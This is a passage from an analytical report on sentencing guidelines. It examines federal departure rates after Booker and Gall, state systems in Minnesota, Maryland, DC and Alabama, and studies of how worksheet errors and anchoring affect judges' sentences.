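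The Supreme Court has since treated the guideline range as a starting point that influences sentences. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), it held that a judge may not use a harsher Manual than the one in force at the time of the crime, even though neither Manual would bind the judge. Its reasoning relied partly on Commission data as evidence that sentences move when the range moves.

### The first three years after Booker

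In the first year after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, judges sentenced within the range in 62.2 percent of cases, down 8.9 points from just before *Blakely*. The share of sentences that judges reduced below the range on their own initiative rose 6.7 points, to 12.5 percent. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2006 report, no earlier change in the law had moved these rates so suddenly. The share of sentences above the range doubled to 1.6 percent.

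The share of sentences within the guideline range fell 8.9 points, from about 71 percent to 62.2 percent, once judges were no longer required to follow the guidelines. Roughly one within-range sentence in eight was lost, so legal compulsion alone seems to have accounted for only a small part of them. The new rate was close to the 63.9 percent of fiscal 2001, when the guidelines were still binding.

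Judges also kept sentencing at the bottom of the range after *Booker*. Between the PROTECT Act and *Blakely*, 60.4 percent of within-range sentences were exactly at the minimum, compared with 58.2 percent in the year after *Booker*. If most of the judges who gave those sentences had wanted to go lower, far more of them should have done so once they could. Some were bound by a mandatory minimum, which *Booker* did not change. For many of the others, the bottom of the range was perhaps the normal sentence.

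One in eight probably still underestimates the effect of making the guidelines binding. A judge in 2005 might have used binding guidelines for seventeen years, and that habit would not have ended on the day of the ruling. Although the guidelines were now advisory, departing from them also still carried more risk than following them. Six of the twelve regional appeal courts had announced that they would presume a within-range sentence reasonable, and in the first year only one appeal court had found a properly calculated within-range sentence unreasonable.

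The rate of judge-initiated cuts reached 14.6 percent immediately after *Booker*, then moved between 9.6 and 13.8 percent from month to month. After those early months, rates changed very little for nearly three years. Over the whole period from *Booker* to December 9, 2007, covering 205,602 cases, the within-range rate was 61.3 percent, less than a percentage point below the first year's rate. These figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Post-Kimbrough/Gall Data Report*.

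### Gall and the slower decline

Three Supreme Court decisions in 2007 clarified what "advisory" meant. *Rita v. United States*, in June, allowed but did not require appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable. *Gall v. United States*, in December, dealt with sentences outside the range. Brian Gall had joined an ecstasy ring as a college student, left it after some months, and built a law-abiding life before his arrest. His range was 30–37 months, but the judge gave him probation. The Eighth Circuit reversed, reasoning that an extraordinary departure needs extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and told appeal courts to review every sentence, inside or outside the range, under the same deferential standard. *Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day, allowed judges to sentence outside the range because they disagreed with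 the policy behind the crack cocaine guideline.

As with *Koon*, the rates did not change sharply at first. In the first ten months after *Gall*, the within-range rate was 59.2 percent, about two points below the *Booker* years, and judge-initiated cuts rose from 12.2 to 13.8 percent. But this time the shift continued. From the decision to September 2011, the within-range rate averaged 53.9 percent. By fiscal 2011 it had fallen to 52.0 percent, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012).

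| | First year after *Booker* | Fiscal 2011 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within range | 62.2% | 52.0% | −10.2 |
| Below, prosecutor sought or accepted it | 23.7% | 27.5% | +3.8 |
| Below, judge-initiated | 12.5% | 18.6% | +6.1 |
| Above | 1.6% | 1.9% | +0.3 |

The rate of judge-initiated cuts jumped 6.7 percentage points in 2005, when *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, and rose another 6.1 points over the next six years. About half of the judges' response was therefore immediate. Almost all of the rest came after *Gall*, since the rate stayed flat between the two decisions. Prosecutors account for more than a third of the later fall in the within-range rate, mostly through wider use of fast-track programs and other agreed reductions, while cooperation departures became rarer.

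*Gall*'s contribution to the slow decline is harder to estimate. The timing fits, and a judge in 2009 had good reason to think that a departure would survive an appeal. But only a small share of defendants appealed their sentences, and the government hardly ever did. At the same time, guideline ranges for fraud and child pornography were rising, and judges who had never worked under binding guidelines were joining the courts. If *Gall* had simply let judges act on disagreements they already had with the guidelines, most of its effect should have appeared in 2008.

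The changing mix of crimes also complicates comparisons over time. Immigration offenses grew from 18.9 percent of the caseload between the PROTECT Act and *Blakely* to 29.0 percent after *Gall*, and fast-track departures became much more common in illegal-entry cases. The rates below, from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2012 report, avoid that problem by covering only drug trafficking.

| Drug trafficking sentences | June 1996 to April 2003 | May 2003 to June 2004 | January 2005 to December 2007 | December 2007 to September 2011 |
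|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | Binding, deferential review | Binding, strict review | Advisory | Advisory, after *Gall* |
| Within range | 55.8% | 63.3% | 53.7% | 47.8% |
| Below, for cooperation | 29.3% | 27.0% | 26.1% | 24.4% |
| Below, judge-initiated | 14.2%* | 4.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |

\* Includes some departures that prosecutors wanted.

Within one type of crime, the rate at which judges followed the guidelines still changed with the law. It rose when appellate review tightened, fell by 9.6 points when the guidelines became advisory, and fell by another 5.9 points after *Gall*. In 2005–2007, when the guidelines were first advisory, the rate was only two points below its level in the *Koon* years. The drop at *Booker* was large partly because it started from an unusually high rate, which Congress had brought about roughly a year earlier.

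### How often judges leave, and how far they go

The growth in departures could have shortened sentences a lot or hardly at all, depending on the size of the cuts. The Commission has measured the size of judge-initiated cuts separately, and it changed very little.

Judges left the range more often after *Booker* than before the PROTECT Act, but the extra departures were mostly small. In the seven months before the Act, the median cut was 12 months, or 40.0 percent of the range's bottom. In the year after *Booker*, the median was again 12 months, but the percentage was lower, at 34.8 percent for guideline departures and 33.6 percent for other below-range sentences. For our robber's 57 months, the typical cut would have shrunk from about 23 months to 19. Cuts of less than a tenth rose from 5.7 to 8.6 percent of the total, while the share of people who got probation when the guidelines called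 for prison fell from 14.5 to 10.3 percent.

This need not mean that any judge became more cautious. If a judge who had always stayed in the range began to take a few months off, the typical cut would shrink even though everyone else went on exactly as before. The longer record shows the same stability. In each of the four legal periods from 1996 to 2011, the average judge-initiated cut was around 40 percent of the guideline minimum, or between 17 and 21 months. (Averages are higher than medians here because a few very deep cuts pull them up.)

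Percentages can mislead for a single crime, however. For people convicted of receiving, possessing, or trafficking in child pornography, the average judge-initiated cut fell from 55.7 percent of the guideline minimum in the *Koon* years to 40.4 percent after *Gall*, but grew from 15 months to 44. Congress and the Commission had more than tripled the average guideline minimum for these crimes, from 36 months to 115, so a smaller percentage cut took more months off the sentence.

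The average prison term did not fall after *Booker*. It was 57 months between the PROTECT Act and *Blakely* and 58 months in the year after *Booker*. Prosecutors were bringing more serious fraud cases, and new laws had raised the ranges. Sentences rose with the ranges, though slightly less than they otherwise would have.

### The gap between the range and the sentence

The gap between the average guideline minimum and the average sentence reflects both how often judges leave the range and how far outside it they sentence. As a percentage of the average minimum, the gap was 17.2 percent in fiscal 2001, when the guidelines were binding, and shrank to 10.2 percent in 2004 under the Feeney Amendment. After Booker made the guidelines advisory in 2005, it widened to 13.1 percent that year and 14.1 percent in 2007, but did not return to 17.2 percent until 2010. It was 17.9 percent in 2011.

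The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Influence of the Guidelines on Federal Sentencing* (2020) extended the measure to 2017, using 862,193 cases. The average sentence was 8.7 months below the average guideline minimum from *Booker* to *Gall*, 9.9 months below from *Gall* to 2011, and 13.2 months below from 2012 to 2017. In percentage terms, the gap grew from 13.4 percent in 2008 to 19.0 percent in 2012 and 24.3 percent in 2014, then eased to 21.9 percent in 2017. Sentences therefore drifted away from the range for about nine years after *Booker*. The Commission's 2012 report puts the 2008 gap at 14.8 percent, so the two series don't join exactly.

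Most of the early widening came from judges cutting sentences more often rather than from deeper cuts. Judge-initiated cuts rose from 12.2 percent of sentences before *Gall* to 17.4 percent in the period after it. At an average of 17 to 21 months per cut, that 5.2-point increase would widen the gap by roughly a month, and the gap widened by 1.2 months.

Some of the steadying after 2014 came from the Commission, which moved the ranges for some crimes toward the sentences judges were already giving. It lowered the offense levels for drug quantities by two in 2014 and rewrote the illegal-reentry guideline in 2016, and the gap narrowed afterwards in both types of case. For theft and fraud, the gap had grown from 7.9 percent in 2006 to 30.4 percent in 2015. In 2015 the Commission raised the dollar losses that trigger longer sentences, to allow for inflation, and revised some of the other increases.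 The gap fell to 26.0 percent in 2016.

The Commission interprets a stable gap between the average sentence and the average guideline minimum as a sign that the guidelines still influence judges. But if prosecutors brought more serious cases, both averages would rise even if judges ignored the guidelines. To better isolate the judges' own choices, the Commission removed cases in which cooperation, a fast-track program or a mandatory minimum had shaped the sentence, along with some it could not measure properly, such as life sentences. In the remaining half or so of cases, the 2017 gap was 16.5 percent instead of 21.9. Most of the difference came from removing people who had cooperated, whose sentences averaged 51.8 percent below the minimum.

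## Departure rates under binding and voluntary state guidelines

Legal force does not seem to be what keeps judges within the recommended range. In Minnesota, where the guidelines are binding, judges departed from them in 28.5 percent of felony cases in 2024. In Maryland and the District of Columbia, where the guidelines are voluntary, the commissions report compliance of 83 and 96 percent. Part of the difference arises because each commission defines compliance differently. But Minnesota's departure rate has also more than doubled since 1981, although its guidelines have been binding throughout.

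### Minnesota since 1981

Minnesota's grid recommends whether a person convicted of a felony should go to state prison, and for how many months. When it recommends against prison, the judge normally "stays" the sentence and puts the person on probation, often with some time in a local jail. Judges can depart from either recommendation. A dispositional departure means sending someone to prison when the grid recommends against it, or staying the sentence when the grid recommends prison. A durational departure is a sentence more than 20 percent longer or more than 15 percent shorter than the length given in the grid.

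If the grid recommends 24 months in prison, any prison term from 21 to 28 months follows the guidelines. A term of 18 months is a downward durational departure, and probation is a downward dispositional departure.

The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2024 Sentencing Practices Report* (2026) covers 44 years of these decisions.

| | Early 1980s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with any departure | 13% (1981) | 28.5% |
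| Cases where the grid recommended prison | 19% (1982) | 38% |
| Of those, people whom judges spared prison | 19% (1981) | 41% |
| Cases where the person went to prison | about 19% (1982) | 24% |

In 2024 the grid recommended prison for 5,407 people, and judges did not send 2,211 of them (41 percent) to prison. In 2021 the share was 46 percent. Judges rarely departed in the other direction. The grid recommended no prison for 8,786 people, and judges sent 33 of them to prison against the recommendation. About 230 more went to prison at their own request because they preferred it to probation.

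The share of all cases in which a judge spares someone prison is the product of two rates:

share of all cases = (share where the grid recommends prison) × (share of those whom judges spare)

In the early 1980s, the guidelines recommended prison in about 19 percent of cases, and judges spared the defendant prison in about 19 percent of those, or roughly 4 percent of all cases. In 2024, the guidelines recommended prison in 38 percent of cases, and judges spared the defendant in 41 percent of those, or 16 percent of all cases. Both rates had roughly doubled, so the share of all cases had roughly quadrupled. If judges had still spared only 19 percent, the increase in prison recommendations alone would have raised that share to about 7 percent.

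The share of people sent to prison has varied by no more than six percentage points over thirty years. Judges' views of who belongs in prison may have changed little while the grid recommended prison for more and more people. Several rule changes contributed to that increase. In 1989 the commission gave serious prior felonies more weight in the criminal history score. In 2002 repeated drunk driving became a felony. When a statute sets a mandatory minimum of more than a year, the guidelines recommend prison even where the grid otherwise would not. The commission does not explain the pattern, and people may also have been coming to court with longer records.

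For some crimes, judges depart from a recommended prison sentence about half the time. Between 2015 and 2024 the guidelines recommended prison in 2,977 cases of second-degree assault, which involves a dangerous weapon, and judges imposed a sentence other than prison in 55 percent of them. The rate was 50 percent for failing to register as a sex offender or other "predatory offender", and 49 percent for felony drunk driving. The assault and registration crimes both carry mandatory minimums, but the law allows exceptions, which judges evidently use often.

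The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2026 Report to the Legislature* (2026) restates the principle that judges should depart only for "substantial and compelling" circumstances. The reasons judges cite most often for sparing someone prison are that the person would do well on probation or in treatment, or has shown remorse. The grid scores the crime and the criminal record, so judges can find such reasons in a great many cases without contradicting the score. The parties appeal the sentence in only 1 to 2 percent of cases, and the prosecutor has often agreed to the departure. As in the federal courts after *Koon*, the rule is formally binding, but appeal courts review few departures.

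Downward departures in the length of prison terms, by contrast, have become less common. In 2001 and 2002, judges gave almost 30 percent of the people they sent to prison a term below the range. In 2024 they gave 17 percent a term below the range, 2 percent a term above it, and 28 percent the exact number printed in the grid. Two rule changes explain part of the decline. In 2005 the legislature widened the ranges to their present size, so some terms that would have been departures became ordinary sentences. A 2016 reform created a separate grid for drug crimes, and below-range terms in drug cases fell from an average of 27 percent in the years before it to 18 percent afterwards.

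In more than half of the downward durational departures in 2024, judges gave a misdemeanor sentence for a felony conviction rather than a shorter prison term. By law, such a sentence turns the conviction into a misdemeanor. Judges did this in 1,033 cases, a record 7.3 percent of all felony cases, and most often for threats of violence and for fleeing the police in a car. Neither felony has a lesser version that a prosecutor could charge instead.

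Minnesota's published departure rate rose by 15 points over the long term, but it would have risen by more under one constant definition. The state widened its ranges in 2005, and in 2015 it stopped counting a defendant's own request for prison as an upward departure. Both changes lowered the rate.

### Two answers to *Blakely*

Minnesota's guidelines had the same constitutional defect as Washington's and the federal ones. After *Blakely* (2004), Minnesota's supreme court held that a jury must find the facts that justify an upward departure. The guidelines stayed presumptive, but they now restrict upward departures much more than downward ones. A judge needs only a reason to go below the range, but usually needs a jury's finding or an admission by the defendant to go above it.

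In Minnesota, upward durational departures fell from a peak of 12 percent of prison sentences in 2000 to about 2 percent. The state's sentencing commission thinks *Blakely* contributed to the drop, along with wider ranges and increases in the recommended sentences, which gave judges less reason to exceed them.

Michigan's guidelines recommend a range for the minimum term. Until 2015, a judge needed a "substantial and compelling" reason to depart from it, the same phrase that Minnesota uses. That year, in *People v. Lockridge*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the system violated the right to a jury trial because facts found only by a judge could force the minimum term upward. The court made the guidelines advisory and struck out the requirement of a substantial and compelling reason. Michigan judges now follow roughly the rules that federal judges have followed since *Booker*.

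### Compliance in Maryland and the District of Columbia

Maryland calls its guidelines voluntary, but the law says judges "shall consider" them, so in practice they are advisory. Judges there sentenced 9,202 cases under the guidelines in the year to June 2025. The Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 83.2 percent of the sentences as compliant, 11.2 percent as below the range and 5.7 percent as above it. Compliance was 77.9 percent in fiscal 2016 and has been above 80 percent since. The commission's 65 percent benchmark goes back to a committee of judges who decided in 1991 that the guidelines would need revising if more than a third of sentences fell outside them.

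For most cases, the commission adds up jail or prison time, time already served and home detention, leaves out any suspended part of the sentence, and checks whether the total falls inside the range. But some sentences count as compliant even when the total falls outside:

- The judge has accepted a binding plea agreement, in which the two sides settle the time to be served.
- The person has already spent longer in jail awaiting sentence than the range allows, and the judge adds nothing.
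- The judge uses drug court, home detention or a similar program, and the sentence would reach the range if the suspended part were included. Violent crimes, child sexual abuse and escape don't qualify.

Binding pleas affect the compliance rate most, because they made up 30.3 percent of cases in fiscal 2025 and all count as compliant. The commission introduced this rule in 2001 on the theory that such an agreement reflects the local view of a fair sentence. Without binding pleas, the compliance rate falls from 83.2 percent to (83.2 − 30.3) / 69.7, or about 76 percent. The published rate does not show how many binding pleas fell inside the guideline range. If all of them did, the share of sentences inside the range would be close to 83 percent, and if none did, it would be no higher than 53 percent.

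Cases without a plea agreement better show what judges do when the choice is theirs. Among people sentenced for a single offense, compliance was 79.8 percent after a guilty plea with no agreement and 76.6 percent after a jury trial. These rates are high for guidelines that judges need only enter a reason on a form to depart from. "Judicial discretion" is an accepted reason, and judges gave it for 6.7 percent of the sentences below the range.

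Maryland's ranges are also much wider than Minnesota's or the federal ones. Two-thirds of drug cases fall into one seriousness category, where the range for a person with a middling criminal record is three months to three years. In the middle of the grid for crimes against people, one range runs from one year to six, while a federal range that starts at one year ends at eighteen months. A Maryland judge can therefore give one year instead of six and still comply, but a federal judge who did the same would be far below the range.

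Even with this much latitude, compliance is lower where the recommended sentences are long. It was 68.6 percent for crimes of violence and 58.9 percent for first-degree assault, where 39 percent of sentences were below the range.

The District of Columbia's guidelines are also voluntary, and its compliance rate is higher than Maryland's. According to the District of Columbia Sentencing Commission's *FY 2025 Performance Accountability Report* (2026), judges chose a sentence within the recommended range or options for 92.9 percent of felony counts. The official compliance rate is 95.9 percent because about 43 percent of the sentences outside the recommendation complied under a recognized departure factor or another rule. Compliance was 94.1 percent even for violent offenses.

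The commission in Washington checks every felony sentence and writes to judges about departures. It sent 76 departure letters in fiscal 2025, and it reports that judges answered 96 percent of its letters about compliance. The letters have no legal force, but a judge who expects to explain a sentence may hesitate to leave the range. The commission had 1,642 felony cases to check that year, and this kind of follow-up would be hard in the federal system, which has 66,000.

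### The systems side by side

| System and year | Legal force | Width of the range | What leaving it involves | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2024 | Presumptive | From 15% below to 20% above a fixed number | "Substantial and compelling" reasons on the record, open to appeal | 71.5% without a departure |
| Maryland, fiscal 2025 | Advisory | Varies, often several times the bottom | A reason on the worksheet | 83.2% compliant |
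| District of Columbia, fiscal 2025 | Voluntary | A range or a set of options | A possible letter from the commission | 95.9% compliant, 92.9% within the recommendation |
| Federal courts, fiscal 2025 | Advisory | Top exceeds bottom by 25% or six months at most | A specific written reason, open to appeal for reasonableness | 51.5% within range |

The figures in the last column do not support a ranking, because the jurisdictions calculate them differently. Minnesota and Maryland count cases, the District of Columbia counts each conviction separately, and the federal figure leaves out cases that the Commission could not compare with a range. The terms also differ. Minnesota reports departures, Maryland and the District report compliance, and the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) reports "concurrence".

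The commissions differ most in how they treat plea agreements. Suppose the lawyers agree on probation for a man whose recommended sentence is 24 months in prison, and the judge accepts. Minnesota counts this as a downward dispositional departure. The federal system counts it as a below-range sentence supported by the prosecutor. Maryland counts it as complying with the guidelines if the agreement binds the judge. The judge's decision is the same in each case, so a state that settles many cases this way can have a high or low departure rate depending on its commission's rule.

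Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal force is the main reason judges stay inside the range. Maryland's rate without binding pleas, about 76 percent, is above Minnesota's. The width of the ranges and how closely each recommendation matches what judges would have done anyway probably explain much of that difference. The table can't separate these influences from legal force, because the systems differ in all of them.

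### Does binding force narrow the spread?

Adherence to guidelines is only a means of getting similar sentences for similar cases. Two studies measure that similarity more directly by looking at how much sentences differ from one another.

John Pfaff, a law professor, compared states in 2006 using national corrections data. As Edwards and colleagues summarize the results, sentences for similar defendants varied less in states with guidelines than in states without them:

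| | Violent crimes | Property crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | up to 35% less variation | up to 21% less |
| Presumptive guidelines | about 57% less | about 54% less |

In Pfaff's figures, voluntary guidelines had at most three-fifths of the effect of binding ones for violent crimes, and two-fifths for property crimes, which seems to fall short of his conclusion that they do almost as much. A state that adopts binding guidelines may also differ from its neighbours in its prosecutors, its plea bargaining and the way it chooses judges, and a comparison between states can't fully allow for those differences.

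Edwards and colleagues avoided this problem by staying within Alabama, before and after its changes of 2006 (to voluntary guidelines) and 2013 (to presumptive ones for many nonviolent crimes). They had 221,934 sentences by 355 judges from 2002 to 2015, and could follow individual judges through the changes. Some crimes never had a worksheet, and these served as the comparison group:

effect of the rule = (change in sentences for crimes it covers) − (change in sentences for crimes with no worksheet)

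The subtraction removes anything that shifted all sentences at once, such as a statewide turn toward leniency. On this measure, voluntary guidelines shortened the average total sentence by about seven months (8–16 percent), and presumptive ones by about 24 months (27–36 percent). The percentages printed in the article, 8–18 and 31–44, are changes in logarithms, which overstate large percentage cuts. The total sentence includes suspended time. Presumptive guidelines still cut the time that people had to serve by around 30 percent, but many of the estimates for voluntary guidelines on that measure were too small to tell apart from chance.

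Edwards and colleagues sorted the judges into four groups by how harshly they had sentenced before 2006. Under voluntary guidelines, the two middle groups shortened their sentences, while the harshest and most lenient judges did not change theirs detectably. After the guidelines became presumptive, all four groups changed their sentences, the harshest judges most.

Before 2013, the harshest judges' raw average sentence for drug and nonviolent property crimes was 101 months, and the most lenient judges' was 64. After 2013 the averages were 64 and 56. The gap shrank from 37 months to 8, almost entirely because the harshest judges gave shorter sentences. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since the same judges also cut about 14 months from their sentences for crimes the change did not affect. The full model, which adjusts for this, estimates that the gap narrowed by about ten months.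 It finds no narrowing from the voluntary guidelines.

Judges selected for past harshness tend to look more moderate later because some of that harshness was luck in the cases they drew. That drift should have appeared soon after the sorting period, in 2006, but the harshest group did not change noticeably until 2013. Prosecutors could also have caused the drop by charging different crimes, and Edwards and colleagues found no shift in the seriousness of the charges around either date. They then looked for a change in 2013 among violent crimes and burglary, whose guidelines stayed voluntary, and found a significant one in 3 of 40 estimates, about what chance would produce.

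A harder problem is that Alabama changed more than the legal force of its guidelines in 2013. The statute, as printed in Justia's *2024 Code of Alabama* (2024), also required the sentencing commission to modify the standards, worksheets and instructions as needed for the new system. If the recommended sentences became shorter for some crimes, part of the 24 months comes from the new recommendations rather than from the duty to follow them. The study also has an author with an interest in the results, since Joseph Colquitt chairs the commission that wrote the guidelines and supplied the data.

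Neither point explains why the harshest judges ignored the recommendation for seven years and then moved sharply toward it. That pattern fits legal force better than any other cause the study considered. It also explains how a voluntary system can have high reported compliance and still leave the widest gaps between judges' sentences, if the few judges who ignore it are those whose sentences differ most from everyone else's.

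Edwards and colleagues expect that sentences would again vary more widely if a state switched from presumptive to voluntary guidelines. Alabama has not tried this. According to the Alabama Sentencing Commission's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), its judges still use a mixture of voluntary, presumptive and mandatory rules, though the state has recently given them back some discretion, including over whether to imprison people convicted of the lowest class of felony.

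## Whether the recommended number itself changes the sentence

Departure counts can't show whether judges follow the recommendation or already agree with it, and neither can comparisons between states with binding and voluntary guidelines.

Comparing sentences before and after a commission changes its ranges has the same weakness. If the public becomes alarmed about crack cocaine, the legislature may raise the recommended sentences while judges, who hear the same news, become harsher too. Sentences would rise along with the ranges, but they might have risen as much if the guidelines had not changed. To see the effect of the number alone, someone would have to give judges recommendations that were wrong at random, as Maryland did by accident for years.

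### Mistakes on Maryland's worksheets

In Maryland, a prosecutor or probation agent usually fills in the worksheet that gives the judge the recommendation. They score the crime and the criminal record, find the matching box in a printed grid and copy out the range. Drug, violent and property crimes have separate grids, with 56, 120 and 48 boxes respectively.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl's *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2011) examined 17,052 sentences that Maryland judges gave to men aged 18 to 35 for a single criminal count between July 2001 and 2004. The researchers used a computer to recalculate each recommended range from the scores and facts on the worksheet. When the result differed from the range in the database, two interns checked the original paper worksheet to exclude typing errors that the commission's staff had made after sentencing. The commission's director then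 reviewed 100 of the remaining cases. He disputed 11, and for another 20 it was unclear whether the worksheet was right, so the researchers tightened their criteria.

There were errors in 1,714 worksheets, 10 percent of the total. In 1,588 of these, someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. In 100, someone had looked up the wrong seriousness score, and in 26 the addition was wrong. The recommendation was too high in 936 cases and too low in 778.

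Many of the mistakes were large relative to the average correct recommendation, which was 45 months at the midpoint of the range. The high errors exceeded the correct figure by an average of 27 months, and the low ones fell short by an average of 18. A few very large errors raise these averages. The median error was 12 months for the high errors and 11 for the low ones.

### What a mistaken month is worth

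A copying error changes the number in front of the judge without changing anything about the crime. Suppose such an error changes our bank robber's range from 57–71 months to 70–87. Judge A, who had 60 months in mind and ignores the range, still gives 60. Judge B, who gives the lowest sentence in whatever range she sees, now gives 70.

Bushway and colleagues compared sentences after right and wrong worksheets with this model:

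sentence in days = a × (correct recommendation in months) + b × (months added by mistake) − c × (months removed by mistake) + controls

The controls include the defendant's age and race, whether he pleaded guilty, whether he had a private lawyer, where and when the court convicted him, who filled in the worksheet, and how common the crime was in that court.

The number *a* reflects both the recommendation's influence and judges' agreement with it, since a crime with a higher score is usually worse and judges would punish it more heavily even without guidelines. Agreement can't explain *b* and *c*, because nothing about the case accounts for the extra or missing months. Both would be zero if judges ignored the worksheet, and as large as *a* if sentences followed the recommendation only because it was there.

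| | Drug | Violent | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 9,983 | 4,630 | 2,439 |
| Wrong worksheets | 1,236 | 226 | 252 |
| Days per correct month (a) | 11.8 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Days added per month added by mistake (b) | 6.1 | 12.6 | 0.5* |
| Days removed per month removed by mistake (c) | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.1* |

\* Too small to tell apart from zero.

Suppose a man convicted of a drug crime has a correct range with a midpoint of 24 months, but someone copies the neighbouring box and the midpoint on the worksheet becomes 36. By these estimates, his sentence will be about 73 days longer (12 × 6.1). If his crime had deserved the higher box, the extra 12 months would have been associated with about 142 more days (12 × 11.8). So about half of the link between recommendations and sentences in drug cases seems to come from the number itself.

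In a violent case, a recommendation set 12 months too high by mistake would add about 151 days to the sentence. One set 12 months too low would take off about 260 days, as much as a correct recommendation that was 12 months lower. The average low error in violent cases was around 22 months, which would take about 16 months off the sentence. The average sentence for these crimes was under 32 months.

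A judge who followed the range month for month would add 30 days to the sentence for each extra month, and none of these figures is close to that. Even in drug cases, an extra month in a correctly calculated range is associated with only 12 extra days. Judges in the study sentenced inside the range less than half the time, but the range still changed the sentences they gave.

In property cases, errors that made the recommendation too high had almost no effect, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about three days a month. The estimate for errors that made it too low is much less precise, and is compatible with no effect or with one as large as that of a correct recommendation.

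Bushway and colleagues think judges ignored wrong numbers in property cases because they knew the usual punishment, as many had come from lower courts that handle a lot of property crime. This is plausible, but the study gives it only mixed support. Drug crimes were the most familiar to these courts, with an average of 297 similar convictions per court and year against 10 for property crimes, yet errors still affected drug sentences. A direct test of whether errors had less effect on common crimes was inconclusive.

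### Who noticed the errors, and who made them

Some people must have spotted the mistakes. A Baltimore public defender told the researchers that he noticed about one wrong worksheet a year. When someone caught an error before sentencing, the wrong number could not affect the sentence, so *b* and *c* understate the effect of a number that everyone believes. The half-sized effect in drug cases could mean that judges gave the recommendation half the weight that the raw link suggests, or that they gave it full weight but knew that about half of the mistaken months were wrong.

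When the researchers let the effect vary with the size of the mistake, they estimated that 12 months added to the recommendation by mistake in a drug case lengthened the sentence by about 136 days, nearly as much as 12 correctly calculated months would. The effect per month shrank as the mistakes grew. This is consistent with courts following small errors and discounting absurd ones, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove it.

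Whether errors were detected might also explain why, in violent cases, low errors have a larger effect than high ones. Defense lawyers had good reason to object to a range that was too high, while the prosecutors who would object to a low one had often filled in the worksheet themselves. But the defense would have had difficulty checking the worksheet, because its copy was the last of six sheets of contact paper, and the Baltimore lawyer said he often had trouble reading it. Bushway and colleagues suggest instead that judges are reluctant to follow a recommendation that is too long and more willing to defer to a lenient one.

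A more damaging possibility is that the lawyers made some of the errors on purpose. A prosecutor and a defense lawyer might agree on a sentence and then write in a range to match. The sentence would then have determined the range, and *b* and *c* would be too large. High errors in drug cases were more common after guilty pleas, which is consistent with this possibility. The researchers couldn't see the negotiations, so they tried two indirect checks.

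The researchers first ran the model again on guilty pleas alone. If plea deals explained the errors, the effect should be stronger in those cases. In drug cases the effect of an added month was weaker, 4.3 days instead of 6.1. In violent cases it rose slightly, to 14.2 days, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 17.7 days for a correct month. Deals remain a possible explanation for some of the high errors in violent cases. The effect of a removed month fell from 21.7 to 13.9 days, the opposite of what deals would produce.

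The other check used invented errors. The researchers picked 1,752 of the 15,338 correct worksheets at random, labelled them wrong, and split each recommendation at an arbitrary point into a "correct" part and a "mistaken" part. The two parts should have the same effect on the sentence, since both belong to the true recommendation, and the check found no statistically reliable difference. In drug cases, each month of invented error was associated with 13.9 more days in the sentence, against 11.7 for each month of the rest. A month of real error had only half the effect of a correct month. If lawyers had routinely filled in ranges to fit their deals, the real errors should have tracked the sentences much more closely. The check cannot exclude a few such deals among the 1,714 real errors.

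Bushway and colleagues also tested whether errors in the recommended sentence affected Black defendants differently. Five of the six comparisons showed no clear difference. In the sixth, which covered violent cases, mistakenly taking a month off the recommendation shortened the actual sentence by about 30 days for other defendants and 21 for Black defendants, but one such result in six tests could be due to chance.

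Much of the effect on sentences had disappeared by the time prisoners were released. The researchers had data on time served for 8,184 of the sentences. A month added by mistake in a drug case meant about three more days in prison. For violent and property crimes, the researchers could not detect any effect of the errors on time served. Maryland, unlike the federal system, has a parole board, which may have undone some of the mistakes, though the smaller sample may also have hidden an effect.

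### Experiments with irrelevant numbers

A wrong worksheet still looks like a recommendation from the commission, so a judge can have good reasons to take it seriously. Psychologists have asked whether a number influences judges even when they know it is worthless. The tendency to stay near a number seen beforehand is called anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

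In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a suggested number changes the sentences German lawyers give. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors read a rape case. A journalist then asked some of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. The one-year group gave an average sentence of 25.4 months and the three-year group 33.4 months, according to Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing*.

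*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the two experiments that followed. In the first, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years of experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor in the case demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions stated that this figure was random. Participants who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences. In the second, junior lawyers with some courtroom experience produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Those who rolled a nine gave longer sentences, although 79 percent of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

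*Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases*, an article from the law firm Carlton Fields, reports average sentences of eight months after a roll of nine and five months after a roll of three. It follows Kahneman's retelling in calling the people who rolled the dice judges, but Englich's description makes clear that they were junior lawyers.

The results are easier to compare as a share of the difference between the numbers:

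pull of the number = (difference between the average sentences) / (difference between the numbers shown)

A 6-month difference between dice rolls changed sentences by 3 months, or 50 percent of the difference. A 24-month difference in the journalist's question changed them by 8 months, or 33 percent. In Maryland, each month mistakenly added to or removed from the recommendation changed the sentence by about 20 percent of a month in drug cases. In violent cases, the change was 41 percent of a month when the error added time and 71 percent when it removed time. It is surprising that dice had a larger effect than an official worksheet did in drug cases. But the German participants had to come up with a sentence from a written case alone, while a Maryland judge had probably sentenced many people for selling drugs.

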